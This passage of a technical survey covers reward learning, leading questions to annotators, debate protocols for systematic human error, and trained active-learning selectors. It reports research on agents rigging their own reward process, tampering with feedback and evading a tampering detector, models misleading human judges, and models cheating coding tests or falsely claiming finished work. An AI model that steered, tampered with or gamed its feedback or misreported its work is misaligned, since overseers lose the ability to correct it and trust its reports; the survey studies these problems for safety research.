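Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side. Money and a stethoscope lie on adjacent squares. The banker reward gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two.

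The experiment compared a standard agent with one whose reward function was whatever the mother would have said if asked. The mother's answer was defined as correct. Each agent learned by trial and error (Q-learning), with 1,000 runs per set-up.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own reward | Its score by the correct reward | Comparison agent's score |
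|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case the agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because it gets the banker reward only by hearing it. The detour is strictly dominated, meaning that another option is better under every reward function considered. Here, going straight to the money would save four steps under both the banker and the doctor reward.

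In the second case the agent avoids learning, because asking would replace half of a reward of 10 with a doctor reward worth at most 0.7 after the trip. A question selector with this incentive would stop sending annotators the pairs where they were likely to correct the policy. A developer who tracked only the number of labels might mistake this for efficiency.

The paper proves that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every possible reward function. For any riggable process, some rescaling or relabelling of the reward functions makes accepting such a loss optimal. A riggable process may therefore look harmless because of its particular payoffs.

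### Which designs create the incentive

Training reinforces steering only if the same optimiser chooses the questions and receives the reward that the answers define, and if training credits the question with the later gain. An assistant meets these conditions if it asks clarifying questions during a conversation, infers a goal from the answers and is trained on its success at that goal.

In many of the usual labelling pipelines, the selector does not gain from particular answers. A fixed disagreement formula receives none of the policy's reward, and a policy that trains only after labelling has finished cannot choose questions. A policy that trains during labelling influences the pool through its outputs, but standard updates reward it for how the current reward model scores those outputs, not directly for making the next reward model give higher scores.

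Developers can also give a trained selector its own objective, such as information gain. The method in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses a robot's questions by weighing the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to answer confidently. This score does not rise merely because an answer points to a reward function that is easy to maximise. If the selector has an accurate model of the chatbot's users, the leading question provides 0 bits and the honest one provides 1, so the selector asks the honest question.

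A selector with an inaccurate model may pick the leading question even if it doesn't benefit from either answer. Suppose that, in the selector's model, answers to the leading question match the user's preference 90% of the time, and answers to the honest question only 80% of the time because comparing two replies is tiring. The estimated gains are then 0.53 and 0.28 bits, so the selector picks the leading question. If the chatbot follows the answers, users still get 4.8.

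Training can make this worse. If the selector is rewarded for reducing the reward model's entropy, each user's answer to the leading question cuts that entropy from 1 bit to 0.47, whatever the user prefers. The selector is rewarded every time, so it can game the criterion without steering, and the reward model becomes confident without learning anything. A separate selector also has the original incentive again if the developer trains it on the finished policy's score under the learned reward, because both models are then rewarded for the same score. Scoring the policy on separately collected honest answers would avoid that, provided the selector can't influence them.

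### Treating answers as evidence about a fixed fact

A second remedy keeps a single agent but changes what it maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses causal diagrams to analyse direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise a fixed, unobserved reward function and treats people's answers as evidence about it. If the agent understands that the leading question is leading, its belief stays at 50% after it hears the answer, so it expects a reward of 5 from asking that question and 8 from asking the honest one.

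The analysis assumes that the answers affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry information only about the intended reward, and are not themselves part of the reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's only incentive regarding the answers is to make them more informative. This incentive can still lead to harm, as in the paper's example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

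The remedy depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of each answer under each possible reward function. Nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to specify it. If the specification is wrong, the agent may also treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

The effect of a wrong likelihood depends on how the agent chooses its questions. Suppose the designer specifies that answers to the leading question are 90% accurate. If the user answers "short", the agent believes with 90% confidence that the user prefers short replies, and it expects a value of 9 from giving one. If the user answers "thorough", it expects a value of 5.4 from a thorough reply. An agent that plans with the designer's model predicts that the two answers are equally likely, so it values the leading question at 7.2 and instead asks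 the honest question, which it values at 8.

An agent that learns by trial and error finds that people answer "short" to the leading question 90% of the time. Its average inferred score from that question is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 8.64, which is more than 8, so it learns to ask the leading question. The designer's model describes an uninfluenceable process, but steering raises the inferred score again because the answers the agent observes no longer match the model that interprets them. The risk is greatest where the policy keeps adapting and the answer model stays fixed.

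Researchers have tried to make the answer model more realistic. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) infers a person's biases along with their reward function and focuses on the uncertainty that matters for its decisions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still discovering what they like. Methods that assume near-optimal choices can fail for such people. In the paper's model, a person who performs better alone does not necessarily do better with a robot's help, because the robot benefits from choices that reveal what the person has experienced.

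The most complete version of the fixed-fact approach is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say these games remove incentives for deception that exist in RLHF. They also name two obstacles to using the games at scale: modelling people accurately and solving intractable planning problems.

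Some evidence from trained agents is encouraging. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated agents collected objects, and only one, the principal, could see which kind counted. The assistant learned this from the principal's movements, and in one experiment it contributed 1.9 of the pair's average 4.7 points. But the simulator rewarded both agents for collecting the true target, so the assistant had nothing to gain from steering. A developer training on real people's preferences does not have that reward signal, which is why the questions are necessary.

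An assistant may hide information from a person even when they share the same, correct reward function. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant may need to do this to learn a preference. For example, if fish is half price today, a diner may order it whether or not she prefers fish to meat. Hiding the discount makes her order more informative, though she may pay more for it. This incentive to hide information disappears if the person can tell the assistant her preference directly, or if she chooses her actions optimally for the whole game instead of for their immediate reward. The same trade-off is likely when a selector chooses what context annotators see.

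There may also be no fixed fact. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the problem to preferences that the AI system can change. In their example, a recommender can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. His first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, but each later one scores +100 by the preferences he has acquired. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will influence him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. Judging every step by his initial preferences avoids that, but it would lock in the conspiracy theories if he started out believing them. They compared eight definitions of alignment for such cases and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

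A leading question can work in the same way, by giving the user a new preference instead of causing them to misreport an existing one. The user's answer would then be accurate when they give it, so no model of answering errors would flag it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allowed the person's preference to change between rounds of a repeated game, and proved fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting.

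### Using the answers people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They compare an agent that maximises whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour with one that maximises the reward function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The first agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope, but the second would gain nothing by doing so.

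In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the process would have produced under that policy. The comparison agent in the grid experiment worked this way, with a visit to the mother as its default. The chatbot's default could be to ask the honest question. It could still ask the leading one, but the answer would not change its reward function.

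This approach does not require the designer to specify a likelihood. The agent can learn to predict how people respond under the default, as long as they respond the same way when the agent does something else. But the method treats those responses as correct. If the default is to ask the leading question, the process is uninfluenceable and 90% of users still end up with short replies. The method also constrains only how the agent gets its reward function. If that function counts smiles, the agent cannot change it but may have a reason to drug people to make them smile.

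Protecting the process from influence also conflicts with letting people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default, so the designer must decide much more in advance.

### Evidence from trained agents

None of these papers reports a trained question selector that learned to steer people's answers. The grid agents come closest in structure, but their "parents" were fixed responses in a 12-square world. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, which found that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. This is evidence that policies can learn to influence the people who judge them, but the experiments tested the content of outputs,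 not the choice of questions.

The closest evidence from larger trained networks involves tampering with answers. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D room. The distance between two movable blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing a block. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose feedback came through a channel it could not alter. When the researchers added a penalty from a tampering detector, the standard agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

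Agents that learned from a supervisor's approval of each action, with no credit for later consequences, tampered less. Their rates were 18% when trained with policy gradients and 26% with Q-learning. When the action shown to the supervisor was sampled independently of the action the agent took, tampering fell to 6% and 12%, and the average return rose slightly. The agent that could not tamper with its feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the policy-gradient version showed no measurable increase over that baseline. The results are averages of two training runs per method, and a pre-trained network stood in for the supervisor.

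The proof behind this method assumes that tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, so the shift gives no action an advantage. A leading question breaks this assumption because the distortion comes from the question. Sampling questions independently of actions would not stop training from favouring the questions that bring the most flattering answers.

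## Theory of human error: when selection concentrates questions where people are wrong

Selection can spoil a dataset even when every question is neutral and every annotator answers as they always would, because people are reliably wrong about some things and a selector may send them more questions about those things. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, analyzes this problem for debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides who wins. To save the judge's time, the debaters usually break the question into sub-questions and follow a single branch, so the judge rules only on the small question at the end.

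The debaters therefore act as a selector, because the question that reaches the judge depends on how they play, and they are trained to win. Irving's post, written for the UK AI Security Institute, follows on from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a longer argument for debate. One of that paper's key assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Irving asks whether that assumption still holds once training has changed the distribution.

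### Natural and induced questions

Irving represents the judge as a function H that takes a question x and returns an answer, which may vary when the same question is repeated. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

Random mistakes are easier to deal with than shared misconceptions. If five people each have an independent 20% chance of getting a question wrong, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if 80% of people share a misconception about the question, a majority of five is wrong about 94% of the time, and adding more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

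The value of ε, the fraction of questions people get wrong, depends on the choice of the question distribution μ. This could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving points out that the two can be very different. Trained debaters might concentrate on an alien set of questions, most of which people get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong about most of the questions the debaters put to her.

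A simple bound shows how much concentration this takes. Let μ(x) be how often a question occurs naturally and ν(x) how often the trained system asks it, and suppose that ν(x) ≤ k · μ(x) for every question. Then

error rate on the selected questions = Σ over wrong x of ν(x) ≤ k · Σ over wrong x of μ(x) ≤ kε

With ε = 1%, the error rate is at most 5% if k = 5 and at most 50% if k = 50. Once k reaches 100, the bound is at least 100% and rules out nothing. These are worst cases, in which the system asks the questions people get wrong as often as k permits. If the system's choice of questions is unrelated to human error, the error rate stays at about 1% however large k is.

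Ordinary label selection can reach a large k without any debate. In the chatbot pipeline described at the start, the selector sends annotators 500 pairs out of 28,000, so each chosen pair is 56 times as common in the batch as in the pool. Suppose annotators would get 1% of the pool, or 280 pairs, wrong by picking a reply they would reject after careful thought. All 280 could end up in the batch, for an error rate of 56%. The selector will concentrate these errors to some extent, even if it wasn't designed to find them, if its score tends to be higher on the pairs people get wrong. That might happen if earlier wrong answers had left the reward models in disagreement about such pairs.

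A selector that writes its own questions has no such ceiling. If it writes a question that never occurs naturally, μ(x) is zero and no finite k satisfies the condition, so good performance on natural questions doesn't guarantee good performance on the questions it writes.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In a debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Irving proposes an extra rule that lets one of the debaters correct the judge, within limits.

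1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which assigns every possible question either 0 (accept the human answer) or 1 (overrule it).
2. R may assign 1 to at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. The debate runs. If it reaches a question that R marks 0, the human answer stands. If R marks the question 1, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

Bob has to commit to R in advance because he could otherwise wait for an answer that hurt his case and overrule that one.

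Suppose Alice defends a false statement by steering the debate towards a question that people get wrong. If people are wrong on at most ε of μ, Bob can use unlimited computing power to mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so the judge is effectively error-free. This holds however often the debate reaches those questions, because the limit on Bob applies to μ, not to the debate.

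Alice can lose even when her statement is true, because Bob can also mark questions that people get right. Irving shows that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

Such an argument must rest on questions that together make up a large enough share of μ. Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's case is a majority vote over many equally common questions, 80% of which people answer in her favour. If those questions make up 5% of μ, Bob can overrule a fifth of them, which cuts her support to 60%, and she still wins. If they make up only 2% of μ, he can overrule half of them, which cuts her support to 30%, and she loses. Bob can also defeat an argument that rests on one rare question, even if the human answer to that question is correct.

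### Why the rule is incomplete

The first gap is the choice of μ. Developers can always learn the induced distribution by recording what the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. Using the induced distribution as μ makes k equal to 1 by definition, but developers then have to assume that people are right about nearly all of the strange questions that trained debaters ask. People's accuracy on ordinary questions is little evidence for that. Developers would also need to recheck the assumption whenever further training changed how the debaters play.

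The classifier is also far too large to write down. Even if questions were only 100 bits long, a full list of Bob's decisions would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Irving suggests replacing the list with Cliff, a frozen copy of Bob. The developer makes the copy after Bob has seen the question under debate but before the arguments begin. To find out whether Bob may overrule the answer to a question y, the developer asks Cliff, then resets him so that no query can influence the next. The developer also asks Cliff about a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. This check needs no human answers but does require knowing μ.

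Cliff would need to think through a great deal before the debate starts, which could be very hard. Bob could avoid this by building up his classifier as the debate moves down the tree of sub-questions, but Irving doesn't know how to make that work. Different parts of the tree can contain overlapping questions, so giving each branch its own share of the overruling allowance isn't enough.

Real debaters also have limited computing power, and can only account for error sets that have a compact description. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful would still hold for them, but he is not confident. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a debate protocol designed for such debaters, but leaves systematic human error to future work.

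### Objections from readers

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare human answers with.

Irving replied with two ways to choose ε. In some areas, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. Comparing these with ordinary judges' answers helps them estimate ε if they also know μ, which he concedes is hard. Developers could instead raise ε until debate stops making progress on something useful, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. He called this option "not amazing", and it is the weaker of the two because it finds the largest error rate that the method can tolerate, which may be smaller than the rate at which people are wrong. But the expert comparison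 will underestimate ε if experts and ordinary judges share a misconception.

Dai's other objection was that Bob might overrule exactly the answers that Alice needs. He replaced the human judge with an oracle that determines whether any given program halts, and took μ to be uniform over programs. If the debate is about one program, T, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant. Bob can overrule all of them and stay far below ε. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

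Dai asked whether Bob picks his classifier after seeing the question. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε, but in the Cliff version the question does come first, so the objection seems to apply. Reversing the order would help because Bob could no longer aim at T. With unlimited computing power, he could still mark every question that people get wrong, but a realistic Bob would have to anticipate human errors on every subject before he knew which one would be debated.

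Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the model of error was too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a predictable direction. Irving did not respond to this comment. The objection matters for the bound because ε describes a judge whose errors are fixed. If debaters can also create errors through flattery or pressure, ε rises along with k, and this becomes the same problem as the rigging described in the previous section.

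### Arguments that tolerate wrong answers

The later paper *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes "robust to an ε-fraction of errors" more precise. It studies a single AI system that has to prove the result of a long computation to a verifier who can obtain only a few human judgements. In the paper, a computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most an ε-fraction of the answers to its own queries change. This definition determines μ, because the reference set is the list of questions the computation asks. The verifier can verify an ε-robust computation by spot-checking on the order of 1/ε answers, ignoring other factors, regardless of how many answers the full computation needs.

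Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement where people supply the answers, because a result that a few human slips could overturn doesn't mean much. To achieve it, they suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Majorities help against independent mistakes, as in the example of five people above, but not against a misconception that most people share. People must also answer nearly all the questions on this particular list correctly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) evaluates computations that query an oracle about many random, sparse views of an image and report whether most of the views support a candidate digit. Because the views are chosen at random, nobody can aim them at the oracle's mistakes.

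In a debate, Alice chooses how to break up the claim, so she could choose a fragile structure. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose that she should lose if she does. In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet this condition, when no more than half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and these are all among the two thirds she counts as support. If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a false report. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false report could decide the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the proposed protocol, he can win by pointing out this fragility.

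This makes it harder to hide a decisive error in a long argument. It protects less against the judge's errors, because Li and colleagues define the correct answer to the final sub-question as whatever the human says. If people are systematically wrong about that sub-question, an honest Alice has to defend the misconception or lose.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) imposes a stricter condition on error rates. Its protocol accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing something false. A language model's answers can steer which questions come next, so the limit has to hold after every possible dialogue history, not just on average. Suppose a check passes false claims half the time after one history in ten, and never after the others. Its average failure rate is 5%, but a model that can steer the dialogue into the bad history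 can raise that rate to 50%.

### Experiments on confirmation bias

This matters in practice only if people's errors cluster on particular questions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which people checked an AI model's answers after learning that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), topics chosen so that few participants would know the answers.

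In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always adopting the model's direct answer.

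Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This is the result most favourable to debate, which also presents both sides.

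In the second experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and then gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right about 36 of the 48. Half of the participants also received a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

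The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

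GPT-4 was in effect selecting questions for people to investigate, and its selections were mediocre. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues report that experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. The experts thought that 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, as were 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

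Deference gives human errors the structure that Irving worries about. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answers would have an error rate of 25% over the 48 questions, and all the errors would fall on the same 12. A selector that asked only those 12 would ask each four times as often, and the error rate would be 100%, exactly kε. A majority vote among people who all deferred this way would make the same errors. The actual participants deferred less completely, but both groups scored close to what they would have scored with full deference.

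Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. This fits a strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores as long as people know things the model doesn't, and its advantage shrinks as models improve.

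These experiments tested simple forms of assistance, with non-experts and models from 2023, and the researchers say we can infer little from them about stronger methods. The researchers also picked the questions themselves, so the experiments show that people share errors, but not that an optimiser will find them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, from debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Its results for judge models varied. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). An ε measured with a judge model may therefore be a poor estimate of the ε of the people it stands in for.

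### The errors that training leaves behind

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimisation finds the places where people are wrong. They consider AI agents that do safety research for human reviewers. Training on the reviewers' feedback rewards work that looks correct to them, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

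Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. If training penalises every error they catch, it might eliminate those 90 and leave the other 10. The reports would have a tenth as many errors, but the reviewers' detection rate would fall from 90% to zero. A developer who relied on the old rate would conclude that almost no errors were getting past the reviewers. Random audits by the same reviewers would miss the remaining errors too.

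Bowkis and colleagues support this more with reasoning than with measurements. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. But they add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The figures therefore show that models under optimisation produce misleading work, but do not measure how far that work has already shifted towards errors that reviewers overlook.

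Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that breaking a problem into parts will be enough. Some sub-questions will still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Decomposition helps if people judge the sub-questions more accurately than the original question, which Bowkis and colleagues consider an open question for safety research.

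## Experiments with selectors that are themselves trained

Like debaters and research agents, a question selector can be an optimiser. Developers can train it using records of how a model improved after earlier choices. In most of the experiments, the selector picks sentences, images or table rows for people to classify, not pairs of replies for them to compare. Training a selector for comparisons would use the same method and face the same main difficulty, which is finding a measurable reward that represents how useful the answers are.

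### Selection as a reinforcement-learning problem

Suppose items arrive one at a time. The state consists of the current model and the candidate item, and the selector can either ask for a label or skip the item. If it asks, a person labels the item and the developer retrains the model. The reward is the resulting change in accuracy on a held-out set of labelled examples that the model never trains on. The run ends when no items remain or the label budget is used up.

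Let A₀ be the held-out accuracy at the start and Aₜ the accuracy after decision t, so that the reward for that decision is Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁. Over a run of T decisions, the rewards add up to

(A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (A_T − A_{T−1}) = A_T − A₀

because every accuracy in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, slips to 50% and ends at 60%, the rewards are 15, −5 and 10, which total 20. The selector gets feedback after every decision, yet it can't earn extra by lowering accuracy and raising it again, or by dragging out the run. A reward for the level of accuracy at each step would lack this protection. Ten idle steps at 60% would then earn another 600 points.

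In practice, developers usually multiply each later reward by a further discount factor γ, slightly below 1, and the cancellation becomes approximate. The total is then

γ^{T−1}A_T − A₀ + (1 − γ)(A₁ + γA₂ + … + γ^{T−2}A_{T−1})

so a run that reaches high accuracy early earns more than one that reaches it late. With γ = 0.99, a gain that comes 100 steps later counts for only 37% as much. If skipping an item also takes a step, each skip takes 1% off the value of everything that follows, which encourages the selector to spend its budget quickly.

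### From one language to another

Fang, Li and Cohn (2017), in *Learning how to Active Learn*, applied this formulation to named entity recognition, which means marking the words in a sentence that name people, places or organisations. They wanted to train a good tagger for a language with little labelled text by labelling no more than 200 sentences.

Their selector receives three inputs for each sentence. One small neural network summarises the words, and another summarises the probabilities that the tagger gives to each word's possible labels. The third input is the probability of the tagger's most likely labelling of the whole sentence, adjusted for length. The selector can therefore learn to choose sentences by their content or by something close to uncertainty sampling.

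Training uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total of future rewards if the selector takes action a in state s. The training data come from a language that already has plenty of labels, such as English.

1. The program hides all the labels, shuffles the sentences and resets the tagger.
2. For each sentence, the selector compares Q for asking with Q for skipping and takes the action with the higher value.
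3. If it asks, the program reveals the stored label and retrains the tagger.
4. The reward is the change in F1 on a fixed held-out set. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the tagger finds most of the names and most of the words it marks really are names.
5. The program stores the step, draws a random sample of stored steps, and moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the two actions available there.
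6. After 200 labels the run ends and a new one begins.

For example, if asking raised F1 by 0.4 and the best estimate for the next state is 12, the target is 0.4 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.28, and an earlier estimate of 11 would move up towards it. Fang and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs, or up to 2 million label requests, which was practical only because the labels already existed.

To move the selector to another language, they represented words as lists of numbers aligned across languages, so that a word and its translation look similar. The selector then made a single pass through the new language. These are the F1 scores after 200 labelled sentences:

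| Selector | German | Dutch | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.6 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 54.2 | 50.1 | 45.1 |
| Trained on English | 57.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Trained on the three other languages | 62.7 | 56.3 | 56.0 |

The selector trained on three languages beat uncertainty sampling by 6 to 11 points, but the savings in labels are less impressive. Uncertainty sampling needed 60%, 25% and 30% as many labels in German, Dutch and Spanish to match what random selection achieved with 200 sentences. The selector trained on English needed 60%, 25% and 40%, which is no improvement, and the one trained on three languages needed 25%, 30% and 25%.

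Unlike their competitors, the trained selectors also kept learning in the new language from held-out F1 scores, which require labelled sentences beyond the 200. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a language with few resources, so they also tested a version with no held-out data, which had to choose all 200 sentences in one batch. It scored 70.7, 69.1 and 63.8. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because this version started with a tagger already trained on English, which had an F1 of around 40 before any new labels. But it also beat random selection and uncertainty sampling when they started with the same tagger, so the held-out scores cannot explain the trained selectors' whole advantage.

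### From one dataset to another, and learning on the job

A selector built for sentences can't take a table of medical measurements as input. In *Meta-Learning Transferable Active Learning Policies by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pang, Dong and colleagues addressed this by adding a second network. It takes histograms of a dataset's features and of the classifier's predictions, and generates the first layer of the selector's network to fit that dataset. They trained the selector on 13 small public datasets, tested it on a fourteenth with a budget of 20 labels, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set.

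The selector's area-under-the-curve score (maximum 100) averaged 70.9 on new datasets, compared with 69.4 for uncertainty sampling and 68.2 for random selection. It was the best method on 7 of the 14 datasets, but scored slightly below random selection on the heart-disease data. It averaged 73.0 on datasets it had trained on. As the number of training datasets grew from 1 to 13, performance fell on those datasets and rose on new ones, which suggests that a selector trained on few datasets learns patterns specific to them.

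Two of the 14 datasets, "diabetes" and "pima", have identical scores to two decimal places under three of the methods. They are probably the same data under two names. If so, the selector had already trained on both of these supposedly new datasets. Without them, its average advantage over uncertainty sampling is still about 1.5 points.

In *Deep Active Learning with Adaptive Acquisition*, Haußmann, Hamprecht and Kandemir (2019) trained the selector during labelling. They argued that a developer who picks a bad criterion finds out only after spending the labelling budget. Their selector ranks images by predictive entropy, takes every twentieth one until it has 50 candidates, and picks five of them each round.

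They considered using held-out accuracy as the reward but rejected it because, in early experiments, the classifier improved faster when they added the held-out labels to its training data. The first part of the reward they used instead is the increase in the probability that the classifier gives to an image's correct label after training on that image. The second part, which rewards variety, is the number of different labels among the answers divided by the number of requests.

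After 400 labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the error rate was 23.7% with the trained selector and 24.6% with random selection, the best of the fixed methods. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the error rate was 6.8% with the trained selector and 6.9% with information gain. On CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), the rates were 69.0% and 69.7%. Both of these last two differences are smaller than the variation between the five runs. Information gain was the best fixed method on MNIST and the worst on Fashion-MNIST, which supports the case for adapting the criterion to the dataset.

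### Trained selection against margin sampling

Desreumaux and Lemaire (2020), in *Learning active learning at the crossroads?*, asked whether trained selectors are worth the trouble for a company. They compared a selector that Konyushkova and colleagues had designed and presented as general-purpose with a simple rule called margin sampling. The tasks had only two classes, so margin sampling was the same as uncertainty sampling.

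The reward in this method is −1 for every label until the classifier reaches 98% of the accuracy it would have with all the labels, so the total reward is highest when the selector reaches that level with the fewest questions. The selector's state is the classifier's predictions on 30 items set aside for this purpose. Three numbers describe each candidate: the classifier's prediction for it, and its average distances to the labelled and to the unlabelled items.

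Desreumaux and Lemaire trained the selector on the original eight datasets and tested it on 20 others, the largest with more than 61,000 items. They used a budget of 250 labels and two types of classifier. These are the scores averaged over the 20 datasets, where each score summarises accuracy over the whole labelling run:

| Classifier | Random | Margin sampling | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|
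| Logistic regression | 80.51 | 82.65 | 82.08 |
| Random forest | 87.12 | 88.45 | 88.08 |

With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the trained selector did not significantly beat the others on any of the 20 datasets, tying on 16 and losing on 4. With logistic regression, it won on 2, tied on 15 and lost on 3. Under random selection, switching from logistic regression to a random forest gained 6.6 points, about three times the largest gain any selector made over random selection.

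The averages hide some large failures. On a fraud dataset with logistic regression, the trained selector scored 74.3, below both random selection (76.7) and margin sampling (81.7). On an artificial dataset called "banana" with the random forest, margin sampling and the trained selector both scored more than six points below random selection. One test dataset also seems to be a training dataset under a longer name, since the two have the same number of entries, mix of features and class balance, but the trained selector gained no clear advantage on it.

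Desreumaux and Lemaire thought it respectable that eight datasets were enough to learn a strategy about as good as margin sampling, a strong heuristic. But margin sampling needs no training, and they thought only an expert in reinforcement learning could tune the learned method's many settings. They compared one method of each kind, so the result does not show how the selectors from 2017 and 2018 would have done.

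### When the reward measures luck

Koshorek, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations*, tried to measure the most a trained selector could gain. They built an "oracle" that uses the candidates' true labels to choose among them, which a real selector could not do. At each step it takes five random candidates, trains a copy of the model on each with its true label, tests all five copies on held-out data, and keeps the candidate whose copy did best.

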